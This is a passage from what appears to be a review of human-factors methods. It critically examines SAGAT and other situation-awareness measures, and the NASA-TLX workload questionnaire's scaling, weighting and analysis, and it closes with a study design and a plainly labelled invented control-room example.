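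The freeze-probe score was mostly noise. Students drew 57.7% of the pointers on the correct side, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. If all the students had known equally little, luck alone would have given their scores over 42 dials a standard deviation of about 7.6 percentage points. The actual standard deviation was 8.6, so luck accounted for nearly four-fifths of the variance. Even if knowledge and performance were perfectly related, the correlation between score and performance would have been less than 0.5.

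The task also involves little comprehension or projection. The pointers didn't stand for anything, so there was nothing to comprehend. They moved at random, so there was also little to predict, and students named the next dial correctly 17.1% of the time, against 16.7% for guessing. De Winter and colleagues accept that their probes may not capture SA Levels 2 and 3, but reply that researchers often use SAGAT with simple tasks and simple questions too. That is a fair criticism of those studies, but it doesn't show what would happen with queries built from an analysis of a real job, where experts can remember a situation because it makes sense to them.

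A study with a more realistic task gives better support for gaze as a measure. Moore and Gugerty (2010) found that air traffic controllers who spent more of their time looking at important aircraft did better both at the task and on SAGAT. Results from other studies vary. In *Physiological Measurements of Situation Awareness*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues reviewed studies that compared bodily signals with established SA measures. Ten of the eye-tracking studies used SAGAT or a variant of it, and in four of them at least one eye measure correlated significantly with the scores.

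People can also look at something without taking it in. In San Antonio, the driver's brief glances at the road were enough for Ford's software to class him as attentive. A gaze measure that counted any look towards the Honda would have misclassified him in the same way. A stricter measure might require a longer look, but even that would not prove that the driver realised the Honda was standing still.

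### Reading awareness from the brain

Brain signals might, in principle, provide information about SA that gaze cannot. In *Physiological measurement of situation awareness*, Festa, Kim and colleagues (2025), including Endsley, tried two methods. Electroencephalography (EEG) records electrical activity through the scalp, and functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) uses light to track changes in blood oxygen near the brain's surface. Participants worked at three levels of difficulty on a computer task that combines several jobs like a pilot's. In a fourth condition, they only monitored automation. The researchers measured SA with SAGAT and workload with the NASA-TLX.

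An EEG index of engagement, recorded from 29 people, predicted SAGAT scores even after the researchers controlled for workload, difficulty, performance and individual differences. This is a stricter test than most physiological measures of SA have been given, because many bodily signals also respond to workload and stress. The fNIRS signals, recorded from 24 people, did not correlate with SA.

EEG could also distinguish active work from monitoring with 76% accuracy. How good that is depends on how much data came from each condition. If all four conditions contributed equally, a program that labeled everything "active" would be right 75% of the time.

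The findings have varied between tasks. Festa, Bracken and colleagues linked both signals to how well people foresaw hazards in an earlier driving experiment, *EEG and fNIRS are associated with situation awareness (hazard) prediction* (2024). In *Physiological Measures of Situation Awareness in Emergency Care* (2026), people with different amounts of medical training treated a simulated emergency. SAGAT scores rose with experience and performance, but Festa and colleagues found no correlation between SA and either brain signal. They measured at only one place on the head, which may be too little, but a practical device for a hospital or cockpit would probably have to be about that simple.

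Combining sensors may work better. *Multimodal approach to situation awareness classification using physiological sensors* describes a model that classifies SA as high or low from six kinds of sensor, using data from 31 people and freeze-probe answers as the standard. Such a model learns to reproduce freeze-probe scores, so it will also learn any systematic error in them. For example, if SAGAT misses knowledge that people use but cannot state, the model will tend to miss it too. However, it could be used during tasks that cannot be stopped.

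### Which measure has the best evidence

Moens and colleagues examined 14 reviews covering at least 477 studies. They found 38 tools for measuring SA and sorted them into self-ratings, observer ratings, probes such as SAGAT and SPAM, and physiological measures. SAGAT had the most extensive evidence of validity, and they recommend it as current best practice. Self-ratings seem to reflect people's confidence more than their knowledge. Observers often agree with each other less when rating SA than when rating other skills, presumably because awareness is hard to see from outside.

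SAGAT leads partly because it has received so much attention. Moens and colleagues acknowledge that the supporting evidence comes from two reviews by Endsley, the 2021 meta-analysis and an earlier one on self-ratings. They are somewhat reassured that these reviews draw on more than 200 studies by many different researchers. That is a reason to trust the underlying data, but not the way Endsley counted the results. Researchers also often validate other tools against SAGAT, which gives it an advantage over any tool that measures a different aspect of SA. One of the 14 reviews, which covered sports research, found that SAGAT scores did not significantly predict performance, perhaps because sport depends so much on physical ability.

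There is much less evidence on reliability. One review checked five SAGAT studies for such evidence and found it in only two. That evidence was favourable but of low quality. No review reported any for SPAM.

Moens and colleagues also found that SAGAT drew the most criticism for being hard to use. Each new job needs its own analysis and queries, and an operator who is flying an aircraft or treating a patient cannot stop to answer them. Moens and colleagues suggest real-time probes such as SPAM for those settings, although the probes also disrupt the work to some extent. They recommend that researchers always publish their queries to make SAGAT easier to use and check.

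## What a NASA-TLX score can and cannot support

Suppose operators' NASA-TLX scores average 40 with one control-room display and 60 with another. A researcher might cautiously conclude that the second display causes more workload. A stronger claim is that the difference in workload is as large as the difference between scores of 20 and 40, and a still stronger one is that the second display causes 50% more workload. There is no true workload value to check the scores against, so the researcher has to justify any of these claims from the ratings alone.

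### Order, distance and ratio

In 1946 the psychologist Stanley Smith Stevens introduced the terms usually used to describe this problem. On an *ordinal* scale, only the order of the numbers matters. Finishing places in a race are ordinal because they don't show whether the winner was ahead by a second or a minute. On an *interval* scale, equal differences between numbers represent equal differences in the quantity measured, but the zero is arbitrary. The step from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius equals the step from 20 to 30, yet 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. A *ratio* scale, such as weight in kilograms, also has a true zero, so "twice as heavy" makes sense.

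Stevens also specified which changes to the numbers on each scale lose no information, as de Winter (2014) recounts in *Controversy in human factors constructs and the explosive use of the NASA-TLX*. On an ordinal scale, one can apply any formula that keeps the numbers in order. On an interval scale, one can change only the zero and the unit, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, and on a ratio scale only the unit. By this standard, a conclusion is sound if no permitted change can overturn it. Comparing averages therefore requires at least an interval scale, and claiming that one score is "50% more" than another requires a ratio scale.

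The NASA-TLX is not a ratio scale. Hart and Staveland accepted from the start that workload has no physical unit and no clear zero. *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?* (Babaei, Dingler and colleagues, 2025) points out that Grier's meta-analysis included two groups of people who only had to wait, and they scored 12.0 and 14.8. Suppose one display scores 40 and a second scores 60. The second score is 50% higher, but if 12 is the real zero, the second display causes 71% more workload.

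Even 71% would be correct only if every step on the scale represented the same amount of workload. Babaei and colleagues cite Estes (2015), in which ratings followed an S-shaped curve as workload rose. Near the ends of such a curve, a large increase in workload raises the rating only slightly.

### Adding up six different things

Unequal steps between ratings can change which of two tasks looks harder. Suppose a questionnaire has only two subscales, mental demand and frustration. An operator rates task A 50 on both, and task B 20 for mental demand and 75 for frustration. An analyst then replaces each rating *x* with *x*²/100, which preserves the order of the ratings on each subscale.

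| | Mental demand | Frustration | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task A, original | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Task B, original | 20 | 75 | 47.5 |
| Task A, transformed | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Task B, transformed | 4 | 56.25 | 30.1 |

Task A looks harder with the original ratings, but task B looks harder with the transformed ones. If the ratings are only ordinal, both versions contain the same information, so the data give no reason to prefer either answer.

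In *The Mathematical Meaninglessness of the NASA Task Load Index* (2023), Matthew Bolton, Elliot Biltekoff and Laura Humphrey applied an existing method for determining a scale's level of measurement to the NASA-TLX's six subscales and overall score. They concluded that in most situations analysts can treat a subscale as interval when studying a group, but only as ordinal when studying one person. Presumably people space their ratings differently, and these differences partly cancel out in a group. They judged both the weighted score and the plain average of the subscales to be mathematically meaningless. They argued that these scores therefore lack construct validity, and advised analysts to evaluate the six subscales separately.

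Even when a group's subscales are interval, their average is meaningful only if they also share a common unit. Suppose task A scores 30 points higher than task B on mental demand, and task B scores 25 points higher than task A on frustration. The unweighted average counts a point on each subscale equally, so it rates task A as harder. But if a point of frustration adds 1.3 times as much workload as a point of mental demand, the 25 points of frustration are equal to 32.5 points of mental demand, and task B is harder.

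The weights should establish how much a point on one subscale is worth relative to a point on another, but the 15 comparisons don't record how much more one subscale contributes than another. The Swing method, which Virtanen and colleagues recommend, comes closer because people judge how much it matters to move each subscale from its worst level to its best. But Swing weights still require equal steps within each subscale, and Bolton and his co-authors found that a single person's ratings show only order.

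"Meaningless" here is a technical term for a statement whose truth depends on an arbitrary choice of numbers. Many statements about totals don't depend on that choice. If an operator rates task B higher than task A on all six subscales, no rescaling that preserves the order of the ratings can give task A the higher total. The criticism matters most when the subscales disagree, which is likely when a machine takes over part of a job. A system that steers a car may reduce physical demand but make the driver more frustrated, and whether the total rises or falls then depends on how the analyst weighs the two.

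### Judging a score by what it predicts

De Winter defends such scores on different grounds, using a distinction from the statistician David Hand. *Representational* measurement uses relationships between numbers to represent relationships between things, as when heavier rocks get higher numbers. In *operational* measurement, the procedure itself defines the attribute, and the numbers are good if they predict something useful. A quality-of-life questionnaire might help doctors predict the risk of suicide even if no single quantity called quality of life exists. De Winter places workload and situation awareness near the operational end, where he argues that any arithmetic is permissible and the dispute over ordinal and interval data is irrelevant.

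Average NASA-TLX scores can show that two displays produced different sets of ratings, but not, by themselves, that the difference is one of workload. De Winter retells a satire by the psychometrician Frederic Lord that illustrates the first point. In it, a professor sells football numbers from a vending machine. The numbers only identify players, so by Stevens's rules nobody should average them. A statistician averages them anyway and shows that someone has tampered with the machine. The averages could show this because the question was about which numbers the machine gave out.

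Under the operational defence, the choice between the two scorings of tasks A and B can be made by testing which predicts better. If squared ratings predicted operators' errors better than the original ratings, an operationalist should use the squared ratings. The defence therefore requires evidence that the scores predict outcomes such as errors, and de Winter doubts that such evidence explains the questionnaire's success.

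He counted Google Scholar results for 22 workload questionnaires in four-year periods. Results for the NASA-TLX rose from 49 in 1985–88 to 2,966 in 2009–12, while those for SWAT rose from 100 to only 219. The growth of Google Scholar's coverage probably explains little of the NASA-TLX's rise, because results for the Cooper-Harper scale, an older rating scale for pilots, only doubled. Babaei and colleagues found that the NASA-TLX also dominated at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction. Of 270 papers from 2011 to 2020 that measured mental workload, only two used another instrument.

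De Winter attributes the growth in the NASA-TLX's use to a Matthew effect, in which whatever is already popular becomes more so. His evidence is that known faults, such as the reversed performance scale, have persisted since 1986 despite the questionnaire's popularity, while rivals that did as well or better in tests attracted few users. But keeping the questionnaire unchanged also lets researchers compare new scores with old ones.

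### A test with 98 people

Babaei and colleagues ran an online experiment to see how well the Raw TLX works for a typical task in their field. Participants typed with only the space bar. Groups of letters lit up in turn, and participants pressed the bar when the group they wanted was lit. Each group stayed lit for one second in the easy version and half a second in the hard one. Each participant did only one version, twice, and rated it each time.

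NASA-TLX scores were higher for the easy version (an average of 52) than for the hard one (48), although the difference was not significant. Raw TLX scores correlated with typing speed at −0.23, accounting for about 5% of its variation. They also correlated at only 0.23 with the Multiple Resources Questionnaire, which asks how heavily a task draws on 17 mental and physical processes, such as short-term memory.

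Babaei and colleagues conclude that the questionnaire may be too insensitive, but the hard version may not have been much harder. They confirmed the difference in difficulty by counting the highlight's moves per character typed, which averaged 5.64 in the easy version and 11.81 in the hard one. But the highlight moved twice as fast in the hard version. Multiplying the number of moves by the duration of each gives about 5.6 seconds per character in the easy version and 5.9 in the hard one. People who typed at nearly the same speed in both versions might reasonably report similar workloads.

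The weak correlation with typing speed, −0.23, is harder to explain away. The analysis counted both ratings from each person as independent, but the correlation would be statistically significant even with 98 independent ratings. An operationalist would consider such a small correlation a poor result, although typing speed is only one of the things a workload score might predict.

### Ticks, rounding and altered scales

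NASA's manual for the paper version says to round a mark between two ticks up to the tick on the right, and de Winter reports that people using this version tend to mark between ticks. The ticks are 5 points apart, so if marks are spread evenly between them, rounding up adds 2.5 points to the average score, while rounding to the nearest tick leaves it unchanged. Two laboratories that round differently could therefore report different scores from identical sheets.

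In *Tipping the Scales*, a dissertation on the same problem as *Design Matters*, Taylor (2026) found that the response format and the rounding rule both significantly changed the distribution of ratings. The format could also affect which differences between conditions are statistically significant. Taylor confirmed that the reversed performance scale contributes to confusion and wrong answers.

Taylor compared how well ratings from different versions of the scale correlated with objective performance in order to choose a better design. This is a sensible operational test, but a scale that tracked performance perfectly would not identify operators who maintain their performance by working harder.

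Many researchers also alter the questionnaire. In a random sample of 75 of the CHI papers, Babaei and colleagues found 14 that described subscales with a non-standard number of points, most often seven. One of NASA's own published versions wrongly describes the subscales as having seven points, which may partly explain this. Analysts can also convert seven-point answers to the usual 0–100 range in different ways. The middle answer, 4, becomes 50 if the analyst sets the lowest answer to 0, but 57 if the analyst divides by seven.

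Five of the papers added subscales, such as annoyance or satisfaction, and six used only some of the standard ones. Most did not make clear whether they had used weights. Only five described the form in which participants saw the questionnaire, although ratings on a computer can differ from ratings on paper. The papers also used 22 terms for what they measured, including "cognitive load", which comes from a separate theory about learning.

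Babaei and colleagues criticise 20 of the papers for comparing subscales without calculating an overall score, but Bolton and his co-authors recommend doing this. Much of the disagreement disappears if researchers limit their claims to what they measured. A rise in the mental demand rating supports the claim that people found the task more mentally demanding, but not that overall workload rose. Two papers in the sample used mental demand alone to measure workload.

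### Dropping subscales

If two subscales nearly always rise and fall together, asking about both wastes time and counts the same thing twice in the total. Babaei and colleagues used the variance inflation factor to measure this overlap. The factor depends on how well the other subscales predict a given one. A factor of 1 means they don't predict it at all, and a factor of 10 means they account for 90% of its variation. The average for the NASA-TLX was 8.36.

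That is hard to reconcile with the Cronbach's alpha of 0.74 from the same data, which implies an average correlation of only about 0.3 among the six subscales. Leaving the constant term out of the regressions, an easy mistake in some statistical software, would inflate the factors in this way, so the real overlap may be much smaller.

Mansikka and Virtanen analysed NASA-TLX ratings from simulated fighter missions to see which subscales could be dropped. They used principal component analysis, which finds groups of ratings that vary together. Mental demand, temporal demand and frustration formed one group, and performance and effort formed another. Physical demand fit neither group well. They recommend using only the first group's three subscales when time is short, because the average of those three had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the Raw TLX and 0.76 with the weighted score.

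These correlations are less impressive than they look, because the three ratings make up half of the total score they are used to predict. Even if all six subscales were unrelated and varied equally, the average of any three would correlate with the average of all six at 0.71. Mansikka and Virtanen acknowledge that they still need to compare the short form with independent evidence, such as physiological signals or performance.

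They would also need to clear up a discrepancy. They write that the pilots' ratings were highest for mental demand and effort, but their table shows frustration highest, at 54.7, and effort at only 41.1. If someone swapped the effort and frustration labels in the ratings, the short form should contain effort instead of frustration.

The best subscales to drop vary from job to job. Mansikka and Virtanen cite a study of surgeons in which physical demand and frustration did little to distinguish harder operations from easier ones, but frustration is one of the three subscales they would keep for pilots. For users of artificial limbs, time pressure varied little between tasks. A training unit that runs hundreds of similar missions can use its own ratings to decide how to shorten the form, but a laboratory testing an unfamiliar system can't know in advance which subscale will matter.

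Dropping a subscale also changes the total. According to the averages in Mansikka and Virtanen's table, leaving out physical demand would raise the pilots' unweighted score from about 43 to 49 for the same missions. Pahr and Di Bartolomeo object to the practice because this shift means the scores can no longer be compared with those from earlier studies. They accept that physical demand may be irrelevant to someone reading a chart on a screen, and that leaving it out may be reasonable when comparing just two designs.

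### The case for and against weights

Pahr and Di Bartolomeo favour the full, weighted procedure because weights add a personal dimension that the ratings lack. In their study, participants who gave weights and those who didn't had nearly the same unweighted average. Weighting raised the first group's score by more than 13 points, mainly because they gave the most weight to temporal and mental demand. But the study had no outside evidence of how hard the chart was to read, so it can't show whether the higher score describes the workload better.

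Virtanen and colleagues reject both the original weights and the Raw TLX. They consider a plain average justified only if the analyst knows beforehand that the six subscales matter about equally. The 15 pairwise comparisons that set the original weights can badly distort people's views because they don't allow ties. If a person thinks five subscales matter equally and the sixth slightly less, the sixth loses every comparison and drops out of the total.

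Weights were originally meant to reduce differences between people. Babaei and colleagues cite Nygren (1991), who found that the reduction came from averaging several ratings, not from the weights. An average of several noisy ratings is steadier than a single rating, with or without weights.

The plain average therefore seems the better default if a study needs a total score. It arbitrarily assumes that a point on one subscale counts as much as a point on any other, but this assumption is the same for everyone and easy to see. Researchers who want to know what matters to each operator would do better with Swing.

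### One rating for a long task

An air traffic controller might spend 55 minutes of an hour at a workload of 20 and the other five at 90, for an average of about 26. In another hour, the workload might stay at 35 throughout, which gives a higher average but a lower peak. A single rating at the end of each hour could rank either hour higher.

Babaei and colleagues describe a framework by Xie and Salvendy that separates momentary, peak, average and accumulated workload. Xie and Salvendy think ratings reflect a mixture of these, but nobody knows the proportions. This is a problem for designers because each kind of workload calls for a different remedy. Spreading the work from the controller's five bad minutes over the whole hour would reduce the peak and leave the average unchanged. A tool that did this well might not change the NASA-TLX score if people rate by the average, but might lower it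 a lot if they rate by the peak.

*NASA Task Load Index (NASA TLX)*, a guide to using the questionnaire with air traffic controllers, warns that it is difficult to capture a task in one rating when a short period of strain interrupts a long calm one. It also warns that controllers are reluctant to admit to emotional stress, which could lower their frustration ratings in particular. Automation makes the first problem more common, since supervising a machine often means long quiet stretches and a sudden demand to take over. Researchers can ask for separate ratings of the quiet stretch and the takeover, or use a shorter instrument such as the Instantaneous Self-Assessment, which people answer repeatedly during the task.

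### Different people, different sixties

De Waard and Lewis-Evans (2014), in *Self-report scales alone cannot capture mental workload*, compare mental work with lifting. The difficulty of a lift depends on the lifter's fitness and training as well as the force required. Operators have no shared standard for rating their workload, so one who answers 40 may have worked harder than one who answers 60.

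This makes comparisons between separate groups very imprecise. In the typing experiment, scores had a standard deviation of 14 in the easy version and 21 in the hard one. With that much variation, a study that splits 98 people into two groups has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 10 points. A typical CHI study has about 20 participants. With two groups of ten, the difference would have to be about 24 points for the same chance of detection.

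Studies in which everyone tries both designs avoid much of this problem, because a person who marks everything high does so for both. But people may rate the second task by contrast with the first. The typing experiment offers some reassurance, because participants typed once after an easy memory test and once after a hard one, and their average scores for the typing were 49.9 and 50.6. However, they were told to rate only the typing and never rated the memory test.

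Comparisons between different kinds of work are weaker still. In a review cited by Babaei and colleagues, Hertzum found an average score of 42 across 556 papers, but the average varied with the field, the technology, the region and whether the study took place in a laboratory.

### Rules for analysis and reporting

Syiem and Velloso (2026), in *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions*, warn that treating ordinal data as if the steps were equal can produce false positives, hide real effects and even reverse the order of two averages. They recommend cumulative link models, which estimate the spacing between the steps from the data. For a rating *Y* and any point *k* on the scale, the model is

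log odds(*Y* ≤ *k*) = *θ*ₖ − (*βx* + *u*)

Here *x* is 0 for the old display and 1 for the new one, *β* is the effect of the new display, and *u* is an adjustment for each person's tendency to rate high or low. The thresholds *θ*ₖ can be any distance apart as long as they stay in order. If *β* is 0.7, the new display roughly doubles the odds of a rating above any given point. A line with 21 ticks needs up to 20 thresholds, which is a lot to estimate from a small study.

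Among the more familiar alternatives, the Friedman test uses only the order of each person's ratings, so it suits ordinal data. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which many researchers choose for the same purpose, subtracts one rating from another, so it requires the differences to be meaningful. Syiem and Velloso are stricter than Bolton and colleagues, whose results would allow ordinary averages of a single subscale across a group. An analyst who uses averages can check them by repeating the analysis with squared ratings. If the conclusion changes, the data are too weak to support it.

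The other rules follow from the problems above:

- Choose the subscales that matter before collecting data, and correct for multiple tests, as with separate SAGAT queries.
- Publish all six subscale results next to any total. If they all move in the same direction, no set of weights can reverse the total. If they conflict, describe the trade-off instead of relying on the total.
- Have the same people rate every design where possible, in varying order. Separate groups need to be much larger.
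- Report differences in points, never as percentages of workload.
- Keep the standard six subscales unless there is evidence for a shorter form in the same kind of work, and don't compare a shortened total with published ones.
- State the number of steps, the words at each end, the rounding rule, whether people answered on paper or on screen, and how the total was weighted, if at all.
- Ask for separate ratings of quiet and busy periods, and say which period each score covers.
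- Record performance as well. A low score can come from an operator who found the job easy or from one who stopped trying.

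## Using both measures in one study

SAGAT can show whether an operator who reports a low workload is still aware of the situation, because one who isn't will get many of the queries wrong. The NASA-TLX can reveal differences in workload that SAGAT misses, such as when two controllers answer every query correctly but one does so with ease and the other at the limit of what she can manage.

| | SAGAT | NASA-TLX |
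| --- | --- | --- |
| What it measures | What an operator knows about the situation at a given moment | How demanding an operator found a task |
| Who judges | The researcher, using the simulator's records or an expert's answers | The operator |
| When the data come in | During freezes at random points | Usually straight after the task, sometimes at a pause or during a replay |
| Preparation | An analysis of the job, a set of queries, a simulator that can freeze, and practice freezes | Scale definitions and a few practice ratings |
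| Use outside a simulator | Difficult, because real work can rarely stop | Easy |
| What a score can diagnose | Which facts, or which SA level, operators miss | Which source of workload is high, if the researcher reports the subscales |
| Main threat to validity | Freezes and queries may change what operators attend to and remember | People use the scales differently, and there is no true value to check a rating against |

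### Why neither can stand in for the other

Researchers could use the NASA-TLX alone, without freezing the task for SAGAT queries, if high workload always meant low SA. *Distribution of Attention, Situation Awareness, and Workload* (Endsley and Rodgers, 1997) reports data on that relationship. Twenty air traffic controllers watched replays of 14 real incidents in which aircraft had come closer together than the rules allow. Each replay stopped twice, two minutes before the loss of separation and when it happened. At both stops, the controllers answered SA queries from memory and then filled in the NASA-TLX, rating the workload they thought they would feel if they were handling the traffic themselves.

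Workload ratings were clearly higher at the second stop, but the answers to the queries did not differ significantly. NASA-TLX scores accounted for at most 6.5% of the variation in any of the 13 SA measures that Endsley and Rodgers tested by regression. The number of aircraft present accounted for 33% of the variation in the share of aircraft that controllers remembered, compared with 6.4% for the NASA-TLX.

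Heavier traffic made controllers worse at recalling callsigns and speeds, but no worse at identifying which pairs of aircraft were too close or soon would be. They apparently lost track of details but not of the most important information, and a workload score can't show which facts an operator has lost track of.

The controllers were only watching, so they were rating imagined workload. Ratings of real work might follow SA more closely. In *Divergence in situation awareness and workload*, Endsley, Dixon and colleagues (2024) tested people who were operating unmanned vehicles on an inspection task. On average, SA fell by about 20% as workload rose. But for 30% of participants, SA did not correlate with either measure of workload, ratings or a secondary task. For another 50%, it correlated with only one of them. A correlation based on one person's results is imprecise, so chance probably explains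 some of this variation. Even so, the average relationship would be a poor guide to a particular operator's SA.

SA and workload can change in the same direction or in opposite directions because both depend on the same limited attention. Checking the displays more often adds work but improves SA, while other extra work leaves less attention for keeping up with the situation.

### Four combinations of SA and workload

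Endsley argued in 1993 that high and low SA can each occur with high and low workload. An air traffic controller might go through all four combinations in one shift. Early on, traffic is light and the display marks any aircraft on converging paths, so the controller knows what is going on with little effort (high SA, low workload). Designers hope for this combination. Then a storm closes a route. The controller concentrates hard to redirect a dozen aircraft and still knows where each one is going (high SA, high workload), but has little capacity left for another problem.

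When more aircraft arrive, the controller deals with the two closest to each other and loses track of the rest (low SA, high workload). Endsley, in *Situation Awareness in Dynamic Human Decision Making*, cites evidence that people under stress narrow their attention to whatever seems central, and may decide before looking at all the information. Later the storm passes and software takes over keeping the aircraft apart. The controller has little to do, stops following the traffic, and can't say which aircraft the software is turning or why (low SA, low workload).

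Low SA with low workload is the combination to look for under automation, because the other results will usually look good. The aircraft stay apart as long as the software works, and a low NASA-TLX score suggests that the software has relieved the controller as intended. A controller with high SA and low workload would produce the same separation and workload results, but SAGAT's questions about the situation can reveal the difference before anything fails.

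Harris, Mansikka and Virtanen, in *Situation Awareness, Workload and Performance*, describe fighter pilots in simulated air combat whose workload and performance were both low when they had a poor grasp of the tactical situation. People work as hard as they think they need to, and these pilots did not realise that they needed to work harder. A low workload score can therefore be a symptom of poor SA.

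Researchers should check SA even when workload scores are high. People often rate long periods of watching for rare signals as mentally demanding, so an operator who has lost track of an automated system may still report a high workload. Because there is no agreed redline for workload scores, researchers also have to compare the automated task with a baseline, such as the same task done by hand.

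### Why operators cannot rate their own SA

Since freezes are troublesome, researchers may be tempted to add a second questionnaire on which operators rate their own awareness. The most popular one is the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART). Operators rate ten items from 1 to 7, and the items form three groups: demands on attention, such as the complexity of the situation; the supply of attention, such as concentration and spare mental capacity; and understanding, such as the quality of the information. The score is

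SART = understanding − (demand − supply)

Much of this formula concerns workload. If a scenario becomes more complex and an operator's demand ratings rise by six points in total, the SART score falls by six, even if the operator knows as much as before. As expected, SART scores correlated with NASA-TLX scores in a 1991 study by Selcon, Taylor and Koritsas, and again in Jones and Endsley's 2000 study of air-defence teams. A display that merely made a task feel easier might improve both scores, and a researcher could mistake this for separate evidence of lower workload and better SA.

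Operators also don't know what they have missed. The driver in San Antonio, who insisted that he had been paying attention, would presumably have rated himself highly. In Endsley's 2020 meta-analysis, self-rated SA and probe-measured SA mostly diverged. In the air traffic study of the extra display window, controllers with higher SART totals did better on Level 1 queries, but those who rated their understanding higher tended to do worse on Levels 2 and 3. Self-ratings can still be useful as a measure of confidence, because an operator who is confident but wrong is unlikely to look for more information.

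In *Measuring Situation Awareness in Complex Systems*, Salmon, Stanton and colleagues compared SAGAT-style queries, SART and an interview in a single experiment, the military planning study in de Winter's list of correlations. Twenty students played a commander who receives reports from simulated soldiers. On a map of their university campus, they marked tall buildings, routes, sensitive and hostile areas, and events such as a fire or a sniper. Their performance score was the share of 25 markers they placed correctly, according to an expert's map. The researchers froze the task at random points to ask the queries. Afterwards, the students completed the NASA-TLX and SART and answered interview questions about their decisions. The researchers compared the interview answers with an expert's account.

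SAGAT scores correlated with map accuracy at 0.66, while SART and interview scores showed no significant correlation with it. The correlation was strongest, at 0.69, for Level 2 queries, such as which locations were most vulnerable. This is encouraging because the Level 1 queries overlapped more with the map task, as both covered the locations of buildings and sensitive areas. If overlap alone had produced the correlation, it should have been strongest at Level 1.

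None of the three SA measures correlated significantly with another, and Salmon and colleagues conclude that they measured different things. That may be right, but with 20 students a correlation must reach about 0.45 to be significant. The largest correlation between any SAGAT score and any SART score was 0.38, so the study could have missed a moderate relationship. It also found no significant correlation between SART and the NASA-TLX, although the two earlier studies did. Performance varied little, with 18 of the 20 students placing at least 80% of the markers correctly, so the students' ranking depended on a few markers.

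### Designing the study

In that experiment, the students rated the workload of a task that the researchers had repeatedly interrupted. Their ratings may have included the effort of memorising the map for the next set of questions. Freezes could also lower the ratings by giving people a rest. A study that uses both measures has to find out which of these effects occurs and whether it is the same for each design.

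To compare two displays, researchers can have every operator use both. Half start with the old display and half with the new one, so that practice and fatigue affect both displays about equally. With each display, an operator completes four scenarios of similar difficulty, two with freezes and two without, and doesn't know in advance which ones will have freezes. The researchers rotate the scenarios so that each one appears equally often with each display, and equally often with and without freezes.

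With 24 operators and four freezes per interrupted trial, this gives 192 freezes per display. A query asked at every freeze therefore gets 192 answers, somewhat more than the 160 or so independent answers needed to detect a 15-point difference.

Operators should complete the NASA-TLX as soon as each trial ends, before anyone tells them how they did. The instructions should ask them to rate only the task and leave the SAGAT queries out of their ratings. Operators may not be able to separate the two, so the main workload result should come from the uninterrupted trials.

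To measure workload at a particular moment, the experimenter can give the NASA-TLX at a freeze, as Endsley and Rodgers did. It should come after the queries, because people could forget the situation if they spent a minute on ratings first. But people who have just struggled with the queries may report more frustration. In Endsley and Rodgers's study, the higher ratings at the second stop could reflect the traffic, the sight of aircraft getting too close, or a second round of questions.

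Where freezes would be too disruptive, researchers can use a replay instead. Harris and colleagues describe a method in which an instructor plays back a simulated mission, pauses at important decisions and asks what the pilot understood at the time. The instructor scores each answer as right or wrong, using the simulator's records where possible. This does not affect workload during the mission, but the replay may help pilots reconstruct things they did not know during the flight.

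Comparing trials with and without freezes shows how much the interruptions changed workload and performance, and whether the changes were the same with both displays. The researchers would need a separate group that never sees a query to measure the effects of expecting the queries and learning from them.

The two instruments produce at least a dozen results, counting each subscale and query, and a few may favour the new display by chance. Before seeing the data, the researchers should therefore name the main query and the subscales they expect to change, set the tolerance bands for correct answers, and choose between raw and weighted totals.

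Researchers also need a rule for conflicting results. For example, they might accept a display that lowers workload only if the 95% confidence interval for the main query rules out a loss of more than ten percentage points. Finding no significant loss in a small study would not be enough.

Researchers who want to know how SA and workload are related should compare each person's trials with one another. A correlation across people also reflects differences in ability and character. Skilled operators may have better SA and find the work easier, while conscientious ones may have better SA because they work harder.

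### An invented example

The figures in this example are imaginary. Managers at a chemical plant want to replace the display in its control room. The old display shows a trend line for every tank and pump. The new one shows a coloured tile for each part of the plant and a list of alarms in order of urgency, and operators can click on a tile to see the trend lines. Twenty-four operators take part in a study with the design above. The researchers have chosen the query about the cause of an alarm as the main query and adopted the ten-point rule.

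These are the average ratings from the trials without freezes:

| Subscale | Old display | New display | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mental demand | 68 | 50 | −18 |
| Physical demand | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | 62 | 60 | −2 |
| Performance (high = poor) | 40 | 36 | −4 |
| Effort | 64 | 46 | −18 |
| Frustration | 52 | 46 | −6 |
| Raw TLX | 50 | 42 | −8 |

Someone who saw only the total would recommend the new display. The subscales show that mental demand and effort account for three-quarters of the improvement, while time pressure hardly changed. Operators were about as hurried as before, but they were thinking less. The SAGAT answers show what they had stopped thinking about:

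| Query | SA level | Correct, old display | Correct, new display |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What is the level in tank 3? | 1 | 71% | 70% |
| Which alarms are active? | 1 | 64% | 78% |
| Which alarm is the most urgent? | 2 | 69% | 70% |
| What is causing that alarm? | 2 | 61% | 41% |
| Which tank will reach its limit within five minutes? | 3 | 48% | 46% |

The average of all five queries falls by only 1.6 points, from 62.6% to 61.0%. The Level 2 average falls by 9.5 points, and all of that loss comes from the query about the cause. Each display has 192 answers to this query. If these are equivalent to 80 independent answers, the 95% interval for the loss on this query runs from about 5 to 35 points. The new display fails the test because the interval includes losses of more than ten points.

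The likely explanation is that operators with the old display had to compare trend lines to work out what was wrong, which was tiring but showed them the cause. With the new display they didn't have to make the comparison, and many never learned the cause. They rated their own performance slightly better than before, so they probably didn't notice that they understood less.

In the uninterrupted trials, the researchers also timed how long operators took to correct a fault. The average was 95 seconds with the old display and 130 seconds with the new one, which suggests that being able to look up the cause with a click did not make up for not already knowing it.

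In the trials with freezes, the Raw TLX averaged 53 with the old display and 50 with the new one. The freezes added three points with the old display and eight with the new one, which reduced the difference between the displays from eight points to three. Perhaps operators with the new display expected to be asked about causes and opened the trend lines to prepare. If so, even 41% overstates what they would know on an ordinary shift.

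The designers could put the two or three relevant trend lines next to each alarm and repeat the study. If operators' answers about the cause become accurate again and mental demand stays near 50, most of the extra work with the old display went into finding the right lines. If mental demand rises back to 68, the hard part was the diagnosis itself, and the plant's managers will have to decide whether they want operators to keep diagnosing faults.

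## What the two measures have shown about operators and automation

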